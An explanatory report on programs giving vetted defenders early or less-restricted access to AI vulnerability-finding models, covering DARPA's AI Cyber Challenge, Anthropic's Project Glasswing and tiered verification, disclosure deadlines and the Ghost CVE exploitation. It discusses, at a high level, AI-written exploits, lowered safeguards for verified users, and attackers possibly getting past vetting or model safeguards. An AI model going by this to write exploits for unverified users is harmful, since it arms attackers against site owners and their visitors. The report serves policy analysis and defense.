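# Giving Defenders First Access to Advanced AI: The Programs and Whether They Shift the Balance Between Attack and Defense

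## What defender-first access is and how it is meant to work

Defender-first access means giving vetted defenders an AI capability earlier, with fewer restrictions or at lower cost than everyone else. The idea took hold in computer security, where AI models became able to find flaws in widely used software and write code that exploits them. Developers and governments that run such programs want defenders to use their head start, the time before attackers get a comparable capability, to repair weaknesses. "Defenders" here covers companies that write important software, volunteers who maintain open-source projects, and security teams inside ordinary organizations. Similar reasoning applies to biology, although a vaccine takes far longer to deliver than a software update.

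### Why one model serves both sides

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use to make it do something its owner does not allow. The attacker and the maintainer, the person responsible for an open-source project, both have to find the flaw first. The attacker then writes an exploit, which is working code or input that uses the flaw, while the maintainer writes a patch, which is a change to the software that removes it. Their work often overlaps beyond finding the flaw, because a working exploit is the most convincing proof that a flaw is real.

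An email from February 2026 shows how close defensive work can be to attack. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had found a flaw in Ghost, an open-source program for running blogs and newsletters. Anthropic's record of the finding, *ANT-2026-69D8H6RP · tryghost/ghost*, includes the email, which one of its researchers sent to Ghost's maintainers. He had confirmed the flaw by hand. He attached an exploit written entirely by Claude and mentioned that he had also tried to write a patch. The exploit took an administrator's credentials from a test site without logging in, and an attacker could have used it against a real site.

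Blocking such work for everyone therefore hurts defenders too. *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic's guide to its scheme for security professionals, says the ordinary safeguards on the company's models can block people who are validating exploits or running authorized tests of their own systems.

### The balance that these programs try to move

The offense-defense balance here means how easily attackers succeed against defenders, given what each side can spend and do. The term comes from the study of war. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, traced it to the political scientist Robert Jervis's 1978 work on what makes conflict likely, and found that later writers had measured it in several incompatible ways. Some compare what each side spends. Others measure the damage done, the leverage a small state gains by threatening a large one, or the inconvenience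 to defenders, such as having to remember thirty passwords. Even spending is hard to measure. Lohn cites his own earlier work, in which cost estimates for offensive operations differed by six orders of magnitude.

Lohn concluded that no single definition would work, and that which way AI shifts the balance matters more than which side is ahead. He gave no overall judgment on the direction of that shift. He collected nine arguments for an offensive advantage in cyber conflict and nine for a defensive one. For instance, attackers need to succeed only once and can choose their targets and timing, while defenders control how their networks are set up and can watch what happens inside them. Lohn called his assessments preliminary and wrote a year before the programs of 2026. But his framing suits those programs well, because a program can shift the balance toward defense even if AI as a whole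 shifts it toward offense.

### The life of one vulnerability

The Ghost flaw began as a zero-day, a vulnerability that the software's maintainers do not know about and so have not patched. According to Anthropic's timeline, the company logged and reported the flaw on February 15, 2026. The maintainers acknowledged the report that day and released a patch the next. The flaw is listed as CVE-2026-26980 in the CVE catalog, the public list of known vulnerabilities.

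Most findings take longer, often because people have to verify them. When Claude found a flaw in the Firefox browser, one Anthropic researcher reproduced it on a separate virtual machine and two colleagues checked it again before the team filed a report with a proposed patch. By then Claude had produced fifty more inputs that crashed the browser, and someone had to examine each one. For its scans of open-source projects, Anthropic pays outside security firms to reproduce the suspected flaws, judge their severity and write the reports. The true-positive rate is the share of checked findings that prove to be real vulnerabilities. A high rate spares maintainers wasted effort, but it doesn't measure how many flaws anyone has fixed.

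The last stage is installation, which is where the Ghost case went wrong. A patch protects users only once they install it. On May 7, eighty days after the patch came out, researchers at XLab, part of the Chinese security company Qianxin, caught attackers using the flaw on a client's website. XLab's *Ghost CMS Mass Compromised via CVE-2026-26980, Now Fueling ClickFix Attacks* describes a mass campaign in which attackers stole the key that controls a site, then added code to its articles to lure visitors into running malicious commands on their own computers. SecurityWeek's *Ghost CMS Vulnerability Exploited to Hack Over 700 Websites* lists pages belonging to Harvard, Oxford and the search company DuckDuckGo among the victims. At least two groups carried out the attacks, sometimes targeting the same site within a day. Most of the owners Qianxin warned did not reply.

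Ghost's developer says the software runs on more than 100,000 websites, so the known victims are less than one percent of them. That count of victims includes only the sites Qianxin identified and leaves out their visitors. Finding, reporting and repairing the flaw took about a day, but the repair did not help the sites that were still running the old version almost three months later.

### Why a patch can help attackers

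A patch also reveals which lines the maintainers thought dangerous, because anyone can compare the software before and after the change. For an open-source project, this takes no special skill, since the altered lines are in a public repository.

In *Policy and Disclosure*, Natalie Silvanovich (2026) of Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, defines the "patch gap" as the time between the release of a fix and its installation. She argues that language models have made it so quick to work back from a patch to an exploit that defenders should plan as if attackers needed no time. She calls this assumption imperfect but reasonable, and offers it as her team's judgment, without measurements. The Ghost attacks fit it loosely. SecurityWeek noted that a file used in them had a creation date of February 16, the day of the patch, but such dates are easy to fake, and Qianxin saw no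 hacked sites until May.

### How long finders keep a flaw secret

Because publication helps both sides, most researchers practice coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the maintainer privately and publish only after a set time or a patch. Anthropic's May 2026 update, *Project Glasswing*, gives the industry's usual terms. The finder publishes 90 days after discovery or, if a patch arrives sooner, about 45 days after the patch. The deadline pressures the maintainer to fix the flaw, and the wait after a patch gives users time to install it. For flaws that attackers are already exploiting, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a shorter target of seven days, with a possible extension of seven more.

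These terms rest on the assumption that a second finder is unlikely to come across the same flaw within three months. In November 2026 Project Zero and Anthropic, two of the best-known finders, gave up that assumption. Project Zero had allowed 90 days for a fix and 30 more for users to install it. Silvanovich announced that Project Zero would now publish each flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not a fix exists, and would cut the period to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), published three days later, allows 30 days for flaws of high or critical severity and 45 days for others, starting with those the company reports from January 1, 2027.

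Project Zero and Anthropic disagree about whether to delay publishing full technical details after a patch. Project Zero has dropped its extra waiting period because, according to Silvanovich, it creates a false sense of secrecy. Anthropic still plans to withhold full details for 30 days, down from 45. The Ghost case gives some support to Silvanovich's view. Anthropic did not publish its full account until June 3, nearly four weeks after XLab caught the attackers, who had evidently not needed it.

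Anthropic reports that separate finders are hitting the same flaw more often, but it gives no figure. Google's *Expanding Transparency*, an announcement about the rewards the company pays for bug reports, puts duplicate reports at fifteen times the 2023 level. That is a count, not a rate, so part of the rise may come from more people sending more reports. Still, it suggests that a flaw one person finds with an AI model will not stay private for long.

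Shorter deadlines have drawbacks. Software makers told Silvanovich's team that an abrupt change would expose users to unfixed flaws, and that some companies might stop trying to meet a deadline they saw as hopeless. In ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins predicted that maintainers would burn out and quit. Anthropic has not always kept to the 90-day deadline. VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, pointed out in June 2026 that ten of Anthropic's findings had passed it unpublished. In November Anthropic acknowledged a backlog of overdue serious flaws and gave their maintainers 30 more days.

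### Four ways to help defenders

The most exclusive form of help is early access to a model that the developer has not released. Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 to provide this kind of access, and by May about 50 partners were using Claude Mythos Preview to search their own code for flaws. Anthropic withheld the model from the public because it believed no company yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. Anthropic also ran the model itself on more than 1,000 open-source projects. When it reported a flaw, it sent the maintainers the finding but did not give them access to the model.

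Developers can instead lower the safeguards on a model for people who prove who they are. Anthropic's verification program has worked this way with three access tiers since October 6, 2026, each tier having its own vetting rules and its own set of permitted requests:

- Defense Access is open to individuals as well as organizations, and covers work such as analyzing malicious software and confirming vulnerabilities.
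- Red Team Access lets up to 75 people in an organization write exploits and carry out authorized attacks on systems they have permission to test.
- Specialized Access, for up to 25 people, covers tests of power grids, flight systems and the like. Anthropic reviews each application together with the US government.

Some requests are off limits in every tier, including those for extortion and attacks that knock a service offline. Anthropic also keeps most participants' data to look for misuse. How much of a head start such a program gives defenders depends on what unverified users can already do with the same model and with rival models.

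Free usage credits lower the price of using a model but don't change when defenders get access to it. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that in August the company set aside $35 million in credits, called the Defender Advantage Fund, for open-source developers to fix vulnerabilities. Cost may limit a volunteer with no budget more than the need for permission does.

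Governments can also pay for defensive tools and release them to everyone. DARPA, the US military's research agency, did this through the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest to build programs, called cyber reasoning systems, that find and patch vulnerabilities without human help. Attackers can download the results too, but the hope is that automatic repair will be more useful to people who maintain software than to people who want to break into it.

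A policy proposal called differential access divides such arrangements into three approaches, ranging from promoting access to denying it by default. Defenders get priority in all three.

### The chain of cause and effect

Defender-first access can reduce successful attacks only if defenders get the capability first, find the flaws that attackers would have found, fix them, and get the fixes installed before attackers catch up. Any of these steps can fail even if the others succeed.

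Defenders lose their head start if a rival developer releases a comparable model without restrictions, or if someone publishes a comparable open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run outside the developer's control. Anthropic expected in May 2026 that many companies would soon have models as capable as Mythos Preview. An attacker might also pass the vetting and get the same early access as defenders.

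Finding many flaws is easier for defenders than finding the ones an attacker will use. Suppose a program contains 100 exploitable flaws, defenders fix 90 of them, and an attacker with a similar model finds ten of the original 100 at random. The chance that defenders have fixed all ten is about one in three, so the attacker still has a way in about two times in three. Defenders' odds improve if both sides' tools tend to find the same flaws, because each fix is then more likely to remove a flaw the attacker would have used. But frequent rediscovery also means that flaws do not stay secret for long.

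The people who fix a flaw may have had no part in finding it. Maintainers have limited hours, and several asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. Installing the fix falls to yet another group. Lohn observes that the defender and the target of an attack need not be the same organization. Ghost's developers, for example, fixed the flaw within a day, but the owners of the hacked sites never installed the fix. For that reason, Anthropic also recommends measures that do not depend on any one patch, such as multi-factor authentication and thorough logs.

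Attackers can catch up either by obtaining a model as good as the defenders', which takes months or longer, or by reading the patch. Publishing the fix for a flaw may end the head start on that flaw at once, however far ahead the defenders' model is.

### The main programs by date

By autumn 2026, restricted access had spread beyond Anthropic. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a cybersecurity policy newsletter, reported that in early September OpenAI rated its GPT-6 Astra model "Critical" for cyber capability and Google reserved its Gemini Cyber model for vetted defenders.

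| Date | Program | Who receives help | Form of help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August 2023 | DARPA announces the AI Cyber Challenge | Everyone, once the tools are public | Publicly funded tools |
| February 2026 | OpenAI starts Trusted Access for Cyber | Users who verify their identity | Fewer refusals |
| April 2026 | Anthropic launches Project Glasswing | About 50 partners by May | Early access to an unreleased model |
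| By May 2026 | Anthropic scans open-source projects | Maintainers to whom it reports flaws | Findings from an unreleased model |
| August 2026 | Anthropic creates the Defender Advantage Fund | Open-source developers | Free usage credits |
| September 2026 | Google restricts Gemini Cyber | Vetted defenders | Access closed to the general public |
| October 2026 | Anthropic divides its Cyber Verification Program into three tiers | Verified individuals and organizations | Fewer refusals, by tier |

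## DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge: automated repair as a public good

The AI Cyber Challenge was the earliest of these programs, and it gave no one early access. DARPA ran it from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, the US government's health research agency, and required the finalists to publish their systems for anyone to use. Free software is what economists call a public good, because everyone can use it and one person's use leaves no less for others. The same is true of a repair to an open-source program that millions of people run. DARPA bet that the published tools would help defenders more than attackers, even though both could use them.

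### From the Cyber Grand Challenge to real software

DARPA had held a similar contest, the Cyber Grand Challenge, in 2014–2016. Automatic systems found, exploited and patched flaws in simplified programs, and teams analyzed and attacked each other's software. *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025), the winning team's report on its AI Cyber Challenge system, describes the older contest as a proof of concept on an artificial kind of computer. The AI Cyber Challenge used the source code of real open-source projects in C and Java, and gave the teams access to large language models. Teams no longer attacked each other's software, and each system worked alone on tasks from the organizers.

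Forty-two teams entered. For the semifinal in August 2024, the organizers hid 59 flaws in five well-known projects, including the Linux kernel and the database SQLite. DARPA (2024) reported that the systems together found 22 of the planted flaws, patched 15, and discovered one real bug in SQLite. The seven best teams received $2 million each and had a year to improve their systems. ARPA-H had joined in March 2024 to ensure the contest covered software that hospitals rely on. According to ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care*, the agency committed $20 million to the prizes and to putting the systems into use.

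The semifinal also exposed a fault in the rules. A patch counted only if the same system had first proved that the flaw existed, which hurt systems that were better at repair than at discovery. In the final, the organizers tested every patch against the proofs from all the teams.

### The rules of the final

The scored round began on June 26, 2025. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account in *SoK*, having studied the code, logs and scores of all seven finalists. Many of these researchers competed, most of them for the winning team, and others worked for Kudu Dynamics, which organized the contest.

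Each system ran for about 143 hours on a budget of $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 for language models. The teams could not intervene once the round had started. A single failure could therefore stop a system permanently, according to *PatchIsland* (2026), a paper on the winning team's patching software.

The organizers scored 48 tasks, which together contained 63 planted flaws. They wrote most of the flaws by hand, imitating old ones, so that the language models could not have seen the answers in training. In 32 tasks, each system received a recent change to a project and had to find flaws that the change introduced, usually within six hours. In the other 16, it had twelve hours to search the whole project. Eight tasks had no planted flaws, so a system could score on them only by finding real ones.

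The scoring paid more for a patch than for proof of a flaw:

| Submission | Points |
| --- | --- |
| Proof: an input that makes the program crash or misbehave | 1 to 2 |
| Patch that removes the flaw and keeps the program working | 3 to 6 |
| Verdict on whether an alert from another analysis tool is correct | 0.5 to 1 |
| Bundle linking the proof, patch or alert for the same flaw | −7 to 7 |

The organizers chose these weights to reflect how much of a developer's time each submission would save or waste. A system earned full points for submitting immediately and half for submitting at the deadline. The organizers reduced the total for each task according to the share of submissions that were correct. The reduction was negligible at 90% correct, 6% at 50%, and 13% at 40%. Those values fit a multiplier of 1 − (1 − *r*)⁴, where *r* is the share correct, so the penalty grew steeply as the share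 of wrong submissions rose. The winning team earned only a fifth of its points from proofs.

### How a cyber reasoning system works

The search begins with fuzzing, which means feeding a program generated inputs until it fails. The tasks came from projects in OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that has fuzzed open-source software continuously since 2016 and found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. Each project comes with harnesses, small programs that pass an input to one part of the software. The fuzzer takes a few sample inputs, alters them at random, and keeps the ones that reach code that no earlier input reached. Additional checks inside the program, called sanitizers, stop it when it makes an error such as reading past the end of its allotted memory, since many such errors would otherwise go undetected.

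Random changes rarely produce a valid input when the input has to follow strict rules. One planted flaw in PDFBox, a Java library for PDF files, required a PDF containing a particular kind of form, which a fuzzer would almost never produce by chance. Six of the seven teams therefore had a language model read the code and work out what a valid input looks like. The model usually wrote a short Python program to build the input rather than writing the input directly. When the fuzzer got stuck, some systems also had a model write an input that would pass the check blocking it.

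Most systems also worked in the opposite direction, starting from a suspicious piece of code. Models and older analysis tools listed candidate flaws, the system discarded the unlikely ones, and another model tried to write an input that would trigger each of the rest. Three teams split that last job between two agents (language models that can run tools and act on the results), one to get the program to reach the suspicious line and one to make it fail there. The fuzzer could start from failed attempts and sometimes alter them into inputs that triggered the flaw.

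A crash counts only after the system has reproduced it and checked that it doesn't repeat an earlier one. Repeats are very common. The winning team's incomplete logs show 1,003 proofs, of which 118 passed the organizers' automatic check, and the team received credit for 43 separate flaws.

To write a patch, a model received the crash report and tools for searching the code, looked for the cause, and proposed a change. The system then rebuilt the program and reran the crashing input. Six of the seven systems also ran the project's own tests. If a check failed, the model got the error message and tried again. Most systems then tested the patch on other crashing inputs before submitting it, since a patch that prevents one crash may not prevent another caused by the same flaw.

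### Team Atlanta, Trail of Bits and Theori

All seven finalists used some version of this process, but they disagreed about how much of it to hand to language models. Some teams took more risk by submitting whatever might score, while others held back anything doubtful, according to interviews mentioned in Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025), a post from just before the results.

The winner was Team Atlanta, whose members came from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, KAIST and POSTECH. They built their system, Atlantis, on the principle that a method was worth running if it found something the others missed. Several independent search programs shared their inputs with each other. Eight patching agents, two of them existing open-source tools, worked on repairs until one produced a patch that passed the checks. Atlantis was expensive to run, at $103,300 for the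 round, but when one method failed, another was usually available.

Trail of Bits, a small security company in New York, came second with Buttercup. Its engineers divided the work into fixed steps and used language models only where older tools didn't work well enough. Four agents handled each repair: one found the cause, one chose a strategy, one wrote the change, and one reviewed failures and suggested corrections. The company avoided the most powerful reasoning models because it believed cheaper ones were good enough when each step was small. It spent less than 40% of what Team Atlanta did.

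Theori, a company with staff in the United States and South Korea, gave the models the most freedom. Its system, RoboDuck, based all its work on a list of suspected flaws and used the model's own probabilities to estimate, with little computation, how likely each one was to be real. It sometimes submitted a patch for a flaw it had not triggered. This can fix flaws that are easy to see but hard to reach, but it risks changing code that was fine. Theori proved more flaws than Trail of Bits and spent less, but about two thirds of its patches were wrong. It missed second place by 8.7 points and would have finished second without the accuracy penalty of 16.3 points.

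| | Team Atlanta | Trail of Bits | Theori |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System | Atlantis | Buttercup | RoboDuck |
| Flaws proved | 43 | 28 | 34 |
| Correct patches / patches counted | 31 / 37 | 19 / 24 | 20 / 63 |
| Spending in the final | $103,300 | $39,600 | $31,800 |
| Final score | 392.8 | 219.4 | 210.7 |
| Prize | $4 million | $3 million | $1.5 million |

### The official results

Together the seven systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%). These percentages appear in the corrected version of DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). DARPA had first counted 70 planted flaws, so some sources give lower percentages. *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, program manager Carney's slides for the award ceremony, gives 77% found and 61% patched, and The Record's *AI Cyber Challenge winners at DEF CON 2025*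 still has the 77%. DARPA's corrected announcement also mistakenly calls the 68% a share of the vulnerabilities the systems identified; that share is 80% (43 of 54).

Teams did much better in the final than in the semifinal, where they found 37% of the flaws and patched 25%. Part of that improvement is surely real, but the two rounds used different projects and rules, and the finalists had a year and $2 million to prepare. Both percentages also combine every team's findings, whereas someone who downloads one system gets only that system's results, and no single system proved more than 43 flaws.

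The systems also found real flaws, which matter more for security. DARPA counted 18 of them, six in C projects and 12 in Java. The maintainers had already found and fixed one of the six C flaws. The teams supplied patches for 11 of the 18, all in Java, and none for the other seven. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real flaws in ten projects, with 12 patched and 13 unpatched.

According to DARPA, the systems took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch, down from two hours in the semifinal. This average does not include the time a maintainer would need to read the patch and decide whether to accept it.

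The cost figure is harder to interpret. Carney's slides give about $152 per success, where a success could be a proof, a patch, a verdict on an alert or a bundle, and total spending of $359,000 across all seven teams. The tables in *SoK* imply roughly 430 correct submissions, not counting duplicates, or more than $800 each. DARPA's figure may be lower because it counted duplicates. Lacrosse, the team that came last, submitted more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw. Dividing total spending by the 43 planted flaws patched gives about $8,300 per flaw, which is too high as an estimate for one system because seven teams were paying to search the same code.

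DARPA compares its $152 with bug bounties, the rewards companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws, which range from hundreds of dollars to hundreds of thousands. The comparison favors the AI systems because a bounty hunter's earnings have to cover the cost of learning the trade and of searches that find nothing, while the $152 excludes the millions spent building the systems. The organizers had already prepared most of the projects for fuzzing, too.

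### How much the scores say about the technology

Zhang and colleagues found that reliability accounted for most of the gap between the teams' scores. Trail of Bits and Theori were competitive early on, then almost stopped scoring after the third and fourth of the seven phases. This was probably because of a task built on Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic, whose compiled files needed about a terabyte of disk space, but the logs are too incomplete to be certain. Lacrosse's system ran out of memory and never recovered. The team called 42-b3yond-6ug proved 41 flaws, only two fewer than the winner, but it lost most of its repair points to a bug in the code that submitted its patches and finished sixth. Even the winning system, Atlantis, failed on every task from one Java project without anyone noticing.

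A low score in this contest may therefore be weak evidence of the quality of a team's methods. To learn how hard the flaws themselves were, Zhang and colleagues tested standard techniques on them one at a time, under much easier conditions. An ordinary fuzzer, given 16 processor cores and up to six hours on each harness known to lead to a flaw, found 34 of the 63 flaws in three attempts. For repair, they gave a working proof of each flaw to a simple patching agent taken from Atlantis and, separately, to Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding tool. The simple agent correctly patched 31 flaws and Claude Code patched 33.

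One standard technique could handle about half the contest when it did not have to cope with limited disk space, deadlines or dozens of other tasks. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system that applied such techniques reliably would have finished in the top three.

The 86% is less impressive given that fuzzing alone could reach 54%, but the language models did help. The fuzzer found 30 of the 40 planted flaws in C and only four of the 23 in Java, where inputs tend to have more complicated rules. The finalists' systems found 22 of the 29 flaws it missed. Fifteen of the 22 were in tasks where the system knew which lines had changed, so it could focus on a small amount of new code. Others lay behind compressed data or unusual text encodings, which a model could handle better than a fuzzer. But every system missed a flaw in the file-transfer program curl that required an input encrypted with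 AES and then encoded as text.

Some failures were much more ordinary. One flaw in systemd, which manages services on most Linux computers, crashed the program only on the second run, so systems that tried each input once threw away a valid proof of the flaw. A security team that adopted one of these systems would run into similar quirks in its own software and need someone who knew enough to spot them.

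### Patches that passed the checks and were wrong

In the same experiment, many patches passed every automatic check but were still wrong, which is a problem for any scheme of automatic repair. Claude Code produced 53 patches after which the program built, the known input no longer crashed it, and the tests succeeded. Two experts read these patches and found that 20 (38%) were wrong. For the simple patching agent, the figure was 26 of 57 (46%).

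Some of the wrong patches treated only the symptom. When a program never finished, an agent would often cap the number of times a loop could run without fixing the cause. Other patches fixed one route to the flaw and missed another. A patch to the image library libavif stopped the crash but gave the wrong colors at the edges of pictures, an error the project's tests didn't check for. In systemd, one patch removed the line that released some memory, so the program slowly leaked it instead.

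An incomplete patch can leave users worse off than no patch, because publishing it points attackers to a flaw that is still there.

The better finalists had lower error rates than the two agents' 38% and 46%. About 16% of Team Atlanta's patches were wrong, and 21% of Trail of Bits'. Shellphish, an academic team that fuzzed the repaired program for five minutes before submitting, got all eleven of its patches right, though it was very selective about what it submitted. Other finalists did worse. 68% of Theori's patches were wrong, and 77% of those from the team All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain, mostly in bursts on one or two tasks. The comparison with the agents is only rough, because the finalists chose which patches to submit while the agents attempted every flaw.

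The experiment used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, and current models probably write better patches. Zhang and colleagues note striking results from newer models by early 2026. Still, if even one patch in six is wrong and the automatic checks can't identify it, a maintainer has to read all six, which takes up some of the time automatic repair is supposed to save.

### After the contest

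Four teams published their systems on August 8, 2025, the day DARPA announced the winners, and DARPA scheduled the other three for later that month. Carney called the results "the new floor," according to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity Thought Bubble*, and said the organizers were meeting regularly with more than 40 government agencies about using the tools.

The systems are free to download, but the finalists designed them for large clusters of rented computers and budgets of hundreds of dollars per task. Zhang and colleagues point out that a volunteer maintainer needs something cheap that works on one machine. Researchers at Georgia Tech have started OSS-CRS, a project to make the systems easier to use on other software. The teams also had to rework their tools for use outside the contest. The scoring program only required data in the right format, but maintainers want a report they can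 read.

DARPA and ARPA-H had set aside another $1.4 million for finalists who used their systems on important real software. Cybersecurity Dive reported that each team could earn up to $200,000, with a limit of $10,000 per project, and that DARPA tracked how the teams dealt with the maintainers. It also reported that when the scheme ended in March 2026, the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux, SQLite and the data store Redis, and DARPA had paid out $830,000, or 59% of the money.

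Finding 83 vulnerabilities is a respectable result, and these were real flaws in widely used software, but the figure counts vulnerabilities found rather than fixes installed. The payments average exactly $10,000 per vulnerability, which is hard to reconcile with a limit of $10,000 per project unless several teams were paid for the same projects. Paid specialists also ran the tools, whereas the contest's larger promise was that maintainers and companies would run them themselves, and there is less evidence of that.

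Adoption is lowest among the operators of critical infrastructure, the group DARPA most wanted to reach. Tyler Nighswander, a researcher at Theori, told Cybersecurity Dive that the company had signed agreements with "fewer than five" of them. Some operators did not understand how the systems would work on their equipment. Some thought their own security staff were enough. Others were interested but could not get permission, which Nighswander called the biggest obstacle so far. Old and heavily customized equipment also makes patching harder, because an operator may have no safe way to test a patch, or no way to install one.

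Carney answers that the operators benefit anyway. Their suppliers build open-source components into their products, so a repair to a common component should eventually reach operators who never signed anything. That is plausible if suppliers update their components and customers install the updates. The Ghost case shows how long customers can take to install an update even on a website, which is far easier to update than a pumping station.

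The finalists also argue that their tools are a cheaper alternative to Anthropic's restricted Claude Mythos Preview. Trent Brunson of Trail of Bits told the same publication that a company might spend $50,000 or $75,000 having Claude search a large codebase and get only trivial bugs. Brunson has a competing product to defend, and he was not reporting a test of it and Claude on the same code.

### What attackers gain from the release

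Nick Reese, a former official at the US Department of Homeland Security, told Cybersecurity Dive that the tools could also give attackers an advantage. Zhang and colleagues write that an attacker could adapt a system to write exploits, learn from their comparison of the finalists' methods, or use the proofs of real flaws from the final before maintainers have fixed those flaws.

To reduce that last danger, the organizers reported the real flaws under the usual 90-day disclosure terms, and DARPA held back the contest data until the maintainers had been told. Zhang and colleagues argue that the published systems repair flaws as well as find them, and so help defenders get to a flaw before attackers can use it. Google's OSS-Fuzz is based on the same argument.

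There are good reasons to think that releasing these systems helps defenders more than attackers. Attackers have no use for the tools that write patches. The tools that find flaws usually stop at a crash, and turning a crash into control of someone else's computer can take much more work. DARPA mostly gave away engineering, since fuzzers were already free and the language models that did the reasoning were already on sale. The finalists spent about 94% of their model budgets with Anthropic and OpenAI. An attacker who downloads Atlantis still has to get past those companies' safeguards or swap in an open-weight model. Only one finalist deployed an open model of its own, so the contest provides little evidence of how well that would work.

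The argument is weaker where defenders are slow. Attackers don't need permission to run one of these systems on an open-source library, don't have to convince a maintainer, and lose only time and money when a finding is false. They also don't need good patches, which took so much of the teams' effort. A project like SQLite or Redis, where specialists have already run the tools and reported what they found, has probably benefited overall. An operator that turned the finalists away has gained only whatever fixes reach it through its suppliers, while its potential attackers have access to the same software it declined.

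## Project Glasswing: early access for the makers of critical software

Unlike DARPA, which published its tools for anyone to use, Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026, that it would not release its newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public. It gave the model to about 50 organizations that build or maintain widely used software, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own systems first. Anthropic named the program Project Glasswing, after a butterfly with transparent wings.

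### The terms of April 7

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, and Anthropic attributes its hacking skill to its ability to write and reason about code. In the weeks before the announcement, Anthropic used it to find thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many programs use to play and convert video. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without detecting the flaw.

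The systems in DARPA's contest usually demonstrated a flaw only by making the program crash, but Mythos Preview could also turn flaws into attacks. In the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers, it combined several flaws so that an ordinary user could take complete control of the machine. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune on the day of the launch that Anthropic worried the model would make large-scale AI-driven attacks more likely that year. Anthropic planned to try stronger safeguards on a less capable model before releasing any model of this class.

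Eleven organizations joined Anthropic as launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 others also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $125 per million output tokens. Split equally among 50 organizations, the full credits would come to $2 million each, enough for 16 billion output tokens, so cost probably didn't stop many participants from searching their code in the first months.

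Anthropic also donated $4 million to open-source organizations to help maintainers respond. Of this, $2.5 million went through the Linux Foundation to two security initiatives, Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, and $1.5 million went to the Apache Software Foundation. The donations were much smaller than the credits, and this split soon looked wrong. By late May, Anthropic was saying that progress was now limited by the time people needed to check, report and patch flaws, rather than by finding them.

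### Why Anthropic chose these organizations

Anthropic looked for partners whose code many other organizations run. When Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, it protects every hospital that installs the update, whereas a hospital that fixes its own booking system protects only itself. Anthropic made this criterion more explicit when it picked a second group of partners in June. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

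This test favors companies whose code many people depend on, without considering how much help they need. Apple and Google already employ large security teams, which would have found some of the same flaws without Mythos Preview. A small water company has far fewer people to find flaws, but far fewer people depend on its code. Choosing large companies makes sense if the model finds flaws that even strong teams miss, and several partners told Anthropic that they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. The benefit also depends on downstream organizations installing the fixes, which the partners can't always control.

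Justin Beals, who runs the security company Strike Graph, told SiliconANGLE (2026) that a list of organizations with access is also a list of targets. He argued that giving access without continuously checking the recipients only slows the risk. An intruder who took over a partner's account could get the model, and might also get the partner's list of unfixed flaws. Organizations must meet Anthropic's security requirements before they get access, but Beals wanted proof that outsiders could verify.

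### From 50 partners to an application form

On June 2 Anthropic extended the program to about 150 more organizations in more than 15 countries. Many came from industries that the first group had barely covered, including power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Anthropic didn't name them, but CyberScoop learned from sources that they included the cloud security company Netskope and the data management company Rubrik.

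Anthropic knew that 200 members would not be enough. It estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would need the most advanced tools, and it expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months. Anthropic could not admit that many members in batches before then.

On August 21, Anthropic took the next step by giving more defenders the model's results without giving them the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access poses the greatest danger because a malicious user can steer the model toward harmful work, while someone who receives only a suggested patch or a security alert has much less room to do so. Anthropic therefore put Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, inside Claude Security, its tool for scanning code. A customer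 chooses a repository, and the tool lists flaws with severity ratings and proposed fixes, which a person has to approve. The customer cannot ask for an exploit. Security companies are building the model into their own products on the same principle.

This arrangement reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because an attacker can use a list of flaws in someone else's software even without exploits. Anthropic says Claude Security scans code that the customer owns, so the remaining risk depends largely on how well Anthropic can tell whose code it is.

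On October 6, Anthropic merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program. According to CNA, a Singaporean news outlet, Glasswing had supplied the Mythos models, while the verification program had lowered the safeguards on Anthropic's less powerful Opus and Sonnet models. The combined program covers all three model families, and any security team can apply.

### Who can join each tier

Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) invites security teams to apply for the level of access that suits their work. The company's public models block most security work, though they still review code, patch known problems and look for flaws in a user's own source code. For anything beyond that, Anthropic sets these conditions:

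| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who may apply | Security teams, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers, individual researchers | Testing firms, and company or government teams that simulate attacks | Organizations authorized to test systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| Permitted work | Investigating incidents, analyzing malicious software, confirming flaws | Also writing exploits and running authorized attacks | Also authorized attacks on critical systems and research into the most severe techniques |
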